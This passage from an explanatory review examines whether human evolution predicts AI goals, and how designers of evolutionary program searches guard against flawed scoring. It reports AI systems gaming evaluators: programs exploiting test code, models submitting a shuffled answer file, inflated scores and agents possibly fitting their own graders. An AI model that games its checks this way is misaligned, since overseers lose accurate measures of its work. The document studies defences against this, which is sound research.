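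Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. A generation of animals goes through billions of steps of learning, and selection then slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits. Pope thinks this loss explains why human abilities grew so suddenly, but that the explanation doesn't apply to AI training, because a model keeps what it has learned from one step to the next. He slightly overstates the loss in animals, since songbirds and chimpanzees learn from their elders.

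In an earlier essay, Pope argued that evolution could not have made people pursue fitness, because none of our distant ancestors had the concept. The desire for fitness therefore did not vary among them, and under the Price equation, selection cannot act on a trait with zero variance. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly argued in 2019 that early humans could not have learned about DNA from anything they saw or heard.

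If AI training is analogous to evolution, a trained AI may want things only loosely connected with its score, but if it is analogous to learning within a lifetime, the AI's values should stay closer to the things that earned rewards. Pope suggests, for example, that someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not use great power to get rid of them.

People don't pursue reward itself. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a member of their family. On this view, an AI would come to value whatever its training rewarded, much as Turner's rubbish robot values clean floors. That is reassuring if the rewards were well chosen, but less so if training rewarded flattery or passing faulty tests.

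In predicting the values of future AIs, Pope gave about 60% of the weight to human learning and about 4% to human evolution. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

Pope's explanation of why evolution failed applies poorly to language models, which already have concepts of fitness, human welfare and their developers' wishes. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that this is grounds for optimism, because training can connect these concepts to a model's motives. It also argues that developers, like animal breeders, can choose what to reward, while the human brain's rewards are largely fixed and sometimes favour cruelty. But language models also have the concept of a grader, which training could connect to their motives just as easily. The experiments with o3 suggest that this sometimes happens.

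Comparing AI training to lifetime learning instead of evolution doesn't remove the original worry either. Human values differ from what the brain rewards, and what the brain rewards differs from what raises fitness. An AI could likewise have goals that differ from its reward, and a reward that differs from its developers' aim. Developers have a large advantage over evolution in closing both gaps, because they can inspect a model's behaviour and change its training within months.

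*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that the human case should not be discarded altogether just because we understand how it happened, since that standard would rule out most arguments from precedent. This is fair, but a known cause limits what the precedent can support. If the reason people don't pursue fitness is that their ancestors lacked the concept, the human case is good evidence about systems that lack a concept of their score and much weaker evidence about systems that have one.

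### What if people had cared only about fitness?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, questions whether human nature is a reason to worry about AI. He thinks it would probably be more worrying if people cared only about fitness, because humans would then be an example of a mind that pursues its training criterion at the expense of everything else.

Garfinkel suggests looking at how particular human motives developed, such as those around violence. On a high estimate, our ancestors killed an average of about 0.25 people each, so killing must sometimes have helped them survive or reproduce. Yet most people today have a strong aversion to murder. The aversion is imperfect, since it varies between people, fails under enough pressure and seems weaker when the weapon is a drone than when it is a rock. Garfinkel gives this a B− as a precedent for training AIs not to kill.

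Another researcher replied that even this grade was too generous, unless AIs face the same sorts of situations our ancestors did. He thought the human example adds little for anyone who already accepts that many goals can produce the same behaviour in training. It is mainly useful for countering the belief that a trained system will naturally settle on the goal its developers intended.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI would develop the kinder human motives. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of their supplement, traces love and friendship to conditions that AI training lacks, such as life in small hunter-gatherer groups whose members had to cooperate, compete and find mates. Language models do learn from an enormous amount of writing by people with those motives. This could lead to similar behaviour, but evolution offers no precedent for it.

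Garfinkel's point shows that the usual argument conflates the worry that an AI might pursue something unrelated to its score with the worry that it might pursue the score itself, flaws included. Humans are some evidence for the first worry and, if anything, slight evidence against the second.

### Which kinds of AI training resemble evolution?

The best match is a system in which selection shapes how agents learn, and the agents then learn during their lives. David Ackley and Michael Littman built one in 1991. Their simulated creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators, and each had two small neural networks. One network chose the creature's actions, and the other rated its situation so that the creature could learn from the ratings. The environment supplied no rewards, so the creatures inherited their standards of good and bad from their parents.

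In the early generations, the creatures' inherited standards were very poor. A creature whose judging network rated predators as good would learn to run towards them and be eaten. Selection gradually favoured creatures with more useful standards. As in the human case, survival and reproduction were the score, the reward system was inherited, and each creature learned its own behaviour. The analogy is therefore most relevant to developers who evolve reward functions or learning rules.

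Other methods match it less well:

| Method | What it changes | Similarity to human evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving reward functions or learning rules | How an agent learns | High |
| Evolving programs or agents around a fixed language model | Code, prompts and tools | Moderate |
| Evolving a model's weights | The weights themselves | Low |
| Gradient training of one model | The weights themselves | Low, though some researchers disagree |

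Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine have lineages, inheritance and selection by results. But the language model inside each agent already has motives from its earlier training, and it writes the mutations with some understanding of what they are for. An agent that keeps memories is closer to the human case, because what it inherits then affects what it learns.

Byrnes thought the analogy would apply if an automated search did most of the design and produced a result people could not explain. He considered this an unlikely route to human-level AI, because learning algorithms take a lot of computing to test and are simple enough for people to design. He was writing when GPT-3 was the leading language model, and models now do much more of the design. But they usually write readable code, which is much easier to inspect than a brain.

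Evolving weights is less like biological evolution than it sounds. A method such as evolution strategies changes the network directly, rather than through a genome. It also discards its altered copies after every step, so no lineages compete.

It is less clear whether gradient training resembles evolution or learning within a lifetime. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* points out that natural selection shaped the brain's structure and its rules for learning, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule that people chose. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that it is more like evolution. Language models need several orders of magnitude more text than a person does, and their training stops before people use them, while humans keep learning all their lives, often from one explanation or a handful of examples. Buckman is right that gradient training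 is not much like childhood learning, but this does not make it like evolution. For predicting goals, it probably matters more that gradient descent directly adjusts the network that does the thinking, which natural selection cannot do.

### What one case can support

Humans show that strong selection on a criterion does not always produce a mind that pursues the criterion, even when the mind becomes clever enough to understand it. But one case can't show how often this happens. Someone who starts by considering every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely can, after one such case, be 95% sure only that the rate is above about 22%. Even that assumes humans are a random example, but people chose this example because humans are the only species able to discuss it.

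Other animals add little evidence, because a squirrel, for example, has no concept of fitness that it could adopt or reject as a goal. Pope counts billions of human lives as separate cases of learning, which gives far more data. But all humans have similar brains and reward systems, so their lives are better evidence about how human values vary than about minds in general.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that experiments on trained AI systems now provide better evidence than the analogy with evolution. Nobody can rerun human evolution under different conditions, and biologists still disagree about which pressures made people intelligent. With CoinRun, researchers controlled the whole training history and could test how changing it, such as by moving the coin, affected what the agent pursued. The researcher who disagreed with Garfinkel proposed a similar experiment with language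 models, which would fine-tune a model in an artificial "ancestral environment" and then change its surroundings. Researchers could repeat such an experiment with different models and environments to start measuring how often a trained system pursues something other than its training objective.

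## What keeps the score and the aim together?

Unlike natural selection, designers of AI systems can improve the evaluator, stop suspected exploits from reproducing, apply less selection pressure, keep a more varied population, or replace the evaluator partway through the search. All of these have drawbacks, and some mainly address a problem other than a wrong score.

### Building a better evaluator

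The most direct safeguard is an evaluator that measures more of the aim and that candidates cannot alter. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, built one around the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 or lower (loss measures how badly the model predicts text) as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. Entrants had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to just under 3.

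A program in such a contest could exploit the scoring, for example by training on the test data or replacing the loss function with an easier one. Candidates could edit any of the code, so the environment supplied its own training data, test data, test passage length and loss function when each program ran, overriding any edits to them.

A search through about 900 programs cut the record from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds. But the safeguard also ruled out legitimate improvements to the loss calculation, because the environment could not distinguish a faster equivalent formula from an easier one.

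Protecting an evaluator doesn't ensure that its score matches the aim. This search ranked programs by their average time per training step multiplied by their final loss. The contest required a loss of no more than 3.28, but a program with a loss 5% above that limit (3.44) would score better than one at the limit if its steps were 10% faster. Jin and colleagues therefore had to apply the limit separately.

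*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes how much work an evaluator can require. The paper concerns a procedure that repeatedly simplifies singular points, such as places where a curve crosses itself. To prove that the procedure ends, mathematicians look for a ranking function, whose value falls as the procedure continues and cannot fall forever. Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to look for one in a simplified setting.

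Some early programs cheated by using information that changed with time, such as how many components the procedure had created so far. This information acted as a clock, and a rank based on a clock can fall at every step without measuring the singularity. Bérczi then gave the programs only a fixed list of measurements of the current state and checked that identical inputs always produced identical outputs.

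The project took about eleven experiments, and most of the time went into the test cases, the penalties and the stopping rules. Whenever a candidate passed too easily, Bérczi added harder cases. One function passed all 71 cases, but Bérczi then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. The test set grew to 100 cases, and a new function passed them all, which supports a new conjecture but doesn't prove it.

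The search system in *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between passing tests and proving a result. Passing a finite set of tests supports a claim only about what the tests cover, whereas a proof checked in Lean can cover infinitely many cases. For example, the system produced a Lean-checked inequality that holds for hypercubes in every dimension. It also tries to refute each candidate, rejects those whose evidence is unresolved, and reruns the final result separately without letting the rerun affect the search.

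On six benchmark tasks, removing the attempts at refutation cut the system's average score from 77.5 to 35.7. The scale may exaggerate the difference, because it sets the worst version at 0 and the best at 100 on each task. The full system won on four tasks, tied on one and lost on one. The comparison measured performance, not how many exploits got through.

Evaluators have to be fast as well as accurate. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) recommends searching with a quick simulator and then validating the results more precisely. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes earlier defences as manual and specific to one task, and proposes repeated rounds of attack and repair instead.

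*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues formally that some exploitation will persist under any finite evaluation. It advises designers to cover the riskiest kinds of behaviour first and to extend the evaluation whenever they give an agent new tools. The argument is weaker for proofs that a program like Lean can check.

### Screening candidates before they reproduce

AlphaEvolve's critique agent looks for flaws in an evaluator before a run. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that instead screens each candidate during the run. A coding agent writes a program and the evaluator scores it. A second agent, running on a cheaper model, then reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the score. Flagged programs cannot become parents.

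The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii added up to as much as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached 2.6358. Some searches also let the agents consult a database of earlier attempts:

| Model writing the programs | Database available | Programs flagged | Best valid score with screening | Best valid score without screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
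| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without screening, the stronger model's searches produced scores above 10 billion. Each radius is at most 0.5, so the true total is at most 13. For the last column, the researchers discarded every score above 3 after the search finished.

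Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that screening helped the stronger model, but that model's best valid scores were the same or lower with screening. With only two runs per condition, the differences could be due to chance. Screening also used up tokens, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs.

Exploits worth 10 billion points did surprisingly little damage. They may have appeared only after the search had found good packings. The search also kept five separate subpopulations and chose 30% of parents from outside the top fifth, so lineages without the exploits could continue.

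In this task, rejecting scores above 3 was enough to remove the obvious exploits. That threshold would miss an exploit that scored 2.64, which would look like a new record. An agent that reads the code could be most useful for catching such exploits, but the study doesn't report how many exploits the agent missed or how many legitimate programs it flagged.

Any filter used in selection becomes part of the score. Selection then favours candidates that score high and pass the filter, including exploits that the filter misses. Even a filter that catches 99% of exploits will probably miss one in a long enough search.

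Whether an exploit spreads after the filter misses it depends on why the filter missed it. If the miss was chance, each copy faces another 99% chance of rejection, so a candidate with two copies will have only 0.02 accepted copies on average. If the filter missed the exploit because of how the code is written, the copies inherit that code and pass too. Ofria's digital organisms inherited a trait of this kind, which made them stop copying themselves under test conditions.

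*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a filter that is explicitly part of the score. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train language models to write machine-learning programs. Some models learned to shuffle the sample answer file supplied with a task and submit it. The developers then had another model, o3-mini, check each program before it ran, and gave flagged programs a reward of −0.5. They report no measurement of how well this worked.

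A penalty of this kind changes the model that writes the programs, whereas Vesper's screening changes only which programs become parents. The model could avoid the penalty by learning to write programs without exploits, or by learning to write exploits that o3-mini doesn't detect.

Designers can avoid some of this by keeping one check out of the search and using it only to audit the winner. But the audit becomes a form of selection if they restart the search every time a winner fails. If every search ends in a different exploit and the audit misses 5% of them, there is a 51% chance that an exploit will pass within 14 searches.

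### Applying less selection pressure

If optimising a flawed score improves the real result at first and then makes it worse, designers can stop the search when the real result peaks. The score doesn't show when that happens, so they need a more accurate measure, which usually takes too many resources to run on every candidate. In the genomics run described earlier, regular checks against the full benchmark could have let designers save the best solution before further search made it worse. If the evaluator is sound, stopping early only gives up further improvement.

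Designers can also keep the search close to a trusted starting point. In an evolutionary search, they have to measure distance from the original candidate, because small mutations can add up over generations. If every child may change ten lines of code, a descendant 200 generations later can differ by 2,000 lines. A small distance doesn't guarantee safety, since a short deletion was enough to produce the program that kept an entire cache instead of compressing it.

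*Quantilisation* limits the pressure more precisely. A quantiliser ranks candidates from a trusted source by score, then chooses at random from a top fraction, such as the best 1%. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method as an alternative to maximising a score that omits something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

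Choosing from the top 1% makes any program at most 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted source. If programs from that source cause £1 of damage on average, the chosen program will cause at most £100 on average, however poorly the score measures the aim. These averages include only harm, with no benefits subtracted.

The earlier example can illustrate the downside of this. In it, 1 candidate in 10,000 has a top-scoring exploit with a true value of 0, and the rest have normally distributed errors.

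| Choose at random from | Chance of choosing an exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 0.01% | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 1.87 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | 2.16 |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | 0 |

Picking the highest scorer from 10,000 candidates averaged only 1.00, so choosing from the top 1% is much better here. Without exploits, choosing from the top 1% would be worse, averaging 1.88 compared with 2.72 for picking the highest scorer.

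Best-of-100 also makes no candidate more than 100 times as likely, and in this example its average value is 1.75. Taylor proved that quantilisation gets the highest expected score for a given limit on worst-case harm, if designers know only that the trusted source does limited harm on average. But quantilisation's advantage over best-of-n can be modest when n is small.

The top fraction also has to be larger than the share of exploits. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that a quantilising agent loses little when few states have corrupted rewards, but its bound guarantees nothing when corrupt states could fill the whole top set. In the Vesper runs where 16.6% of programs were flagged, the top 10% could have consisted entirely of exploits.

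Repeated selection weakens the guarantee further. If each generation consists of copies of candidates drawn at random from the top half of the last, a type's share of the population can double every generation. Fourteen doublings multiply a share by 16,384, so an exploit that began in 1 candidate in 10,000 could spread to the whole population. New mutations can also add more exploits, so the guarantee is much more useful for a single round of selection than for a long evolutionary run.

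*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantiliser is more powerful than its trusted source only to the extent that it is also more dangerous. Choosing from the top 1% also requires generating about 100 candidates for every one used. For program search, the obvious trusted source would be a language model's independent attempts, but a search limited to those could not build on its own earlier improvements.

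### Keeping the population diverse

A search that breeds only from the highest scorers can get stuck at a local optimum. For example, robots in a maze that score points for finishing close to the exit may evolve to drive into a dead end beside it, because leaving the dead end first takes them further from the exit. *Novelty search* instead rewards robots for finishing where earlier ones have not, whatever the distance to the exit, so some eventually leave the dead end. *Quality-diversity* methods combine selection for high scores with a search for varied behaviour. MAP-Elites, a common version, sorts candidates by behaviour into the cells of a grid and keeps the highest scorer in each.

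Diversity doesn't correct a wrong score. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 project that used MAP-Elites to collect prompts that made a language model give unsafe answers. A reward model scored how unsafe each answer was. Some of the evolved prompts were so unusual that the reward model began to classify safe answers as unsafe, so the search favoured those prompts. The researchers switched to a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them separately, which was harder to exploit.

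A grid that keeps a separate cell for each kind of behaviour can still limit the damage. An exploit that works for only one kind of behaviour can't displace candidates in other cells, so designers can restart from candidates that don't use it. Novelty search can't exploit a score that it doesn't use, but its measure of novelty can also be flawed. If the measure is based on where a robot finishes, it will count falling through a gap in the simulator's floor as novel behaviour.

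Selecting on several objectives can help with either problem, depending on what the objectives measure. The search in *Frontis-MA1* picks parents with probability proportional to the sum of three numbers between 0 and 1, which represent the parent's score, how much its children's scores vary and how few children it has. A parent with the top score, children with identical scores and the most children totals 1. A parent with a middling score (0.5), the most varied children's scores (1) and 2 children when the largest number for any parent is 20 (0.9) totals 2.4, so the search is 2.4 times as likely to pick it. This encourages exploration, but the original score is still the only measure of quality.

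A horse breeder who selects for bone strength as well as speed partly corrects the fault in scoring on speed alone, but the result depends on how the breeder combines the two. A common method, *Pareto selection*, keeps every candidate unless another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. This rule would always keep the fastest horse, however weak its bones. In software, it would also keep a program that exploits the speed test to get an unbeatable score. A minimum standard on each objective would remove both the horse and the program.

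### Evaluators that change during the search

A long search has many chances to find the flaws in a fixed evaluator. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, evolve the evaluators along with the agents they judge. Each candidate is a workspace containing agents that do a task, agents that evaluate the work, and an agent that edits the workspace. The search goes as follows:

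1. The system freezes one evaluator, which judges all the task agents' work.
2. New workspaces bring new evaluators. The system tests these on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
3. At a checkpoint, the evaluator that does best on the anchor takes over. In a tie, the current one stays.
4. After a change, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that all agents compete under the same standard.

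The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, the value that its true accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding. An evaluator that got 80 of 100 examples right has an estimate of about 0.73, so it would beat one that got 9 of 10 right, whose estimate is about 0.64. Agents can edit the evaluators but not the scoring system that compares them, so an evaluator can't replace another simply by approving of the current agents' work.

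The clearest evidence for replacing evaluators comes from a test in which agents wrote scientific papers and a fixed reviewer judged them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers, so its verdicts no longer showed which agents wrote better papers. It also judged only 78% of the human-written papers correctly. When the system replaced reviewers during the search, accuracy reached about 91%, though with a wide margin of error.

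The gains in coding were small. On DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, the best agent solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks, compared with 21 for an agent evolved without a changing code reviewer. On Polyglot, the figures were 119 and 116 of 166. Each comparison is based on one search per method.

Better reviewing probably didn't cause much of the DeepSWE gain. The winning coder appeared after three changes of reviewer, but every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of failing code changes. Only the last could usefully distinguish working changes from failing ones, and it was very strict, accepting 35% of working changes and 21% of failing ones. The winning coder may have benefited from improvements to code it shared with the reviewer, or from luck.

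Iacob and colleagues also tried changing the tasks instead of the judge. Agents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the search gradually added obstacles. The held-out task was jumping. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without them.

In a paper-writing test, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the best co-evolved writer, compared with 21.8% from a writer evolved under a fixed reviewer. One panel member not used in the search raised its acceptance rate from 12% to 40%, so the gain was not limited to the writer's own reviewer. But no human experts judged the papers, and all four reviewers ran on the same language model, GPT-5.5, so they may have shared its weaknesses.

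The system also had a rule meant to make reviewers less lenient towards AI-written papers. Whenever a reviewer was replaced, later reviewers earned credit for rejecting papers it had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both AI-written and human-written papers, but its accuracy on human-written papers fell from 84% to 80%. The rule rewards rejecting good papers as well as bad ones. Equal acceptance rates are also fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good.

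The results for mathematical proofs suggest that an agent and its evaluator may have adapted to each other. Three graders marked each agent's proofs of 20 Olympiad problems. For the other agents, all three gave full marks to the same number of proofs. For the best co-evolved agent, its own co-evolved grader gave full marks to 12 proofs, while the others gave full marks to 8 and 9. The co-evolved grader could be right, since it matched human grades better than the others on a separate set of proofs, but the same pattern would appear if the agent had learned to satisfy its grader. Without that grader's marks, the agent's average was 4.03 out of 7, about the same as the 4.08 for a human-designed system.

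Without an anchor, writers and reviewers could come to agree on the wrong standard. Reviewers who liked confident prose would select confident writers, and reviewers who checked the evidence would have no advantage. An anchor makes this harder, but Iacob and colleagues warn that evaluators can still drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that a good anchor confines evaluators to its own judgements.

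Even an accurate anchor may not cover what evolution produces. A reviewer could judge human papers well but misjudge an unusual kind of AI-written paper. Writers would then evolve towards that kind while the reviewer's anchor score stayed high. To catch this, people would have to keep judging samples of the evolved papers and adding them to the anchor, much as Bérczi kept adding counterexamples to the test set.
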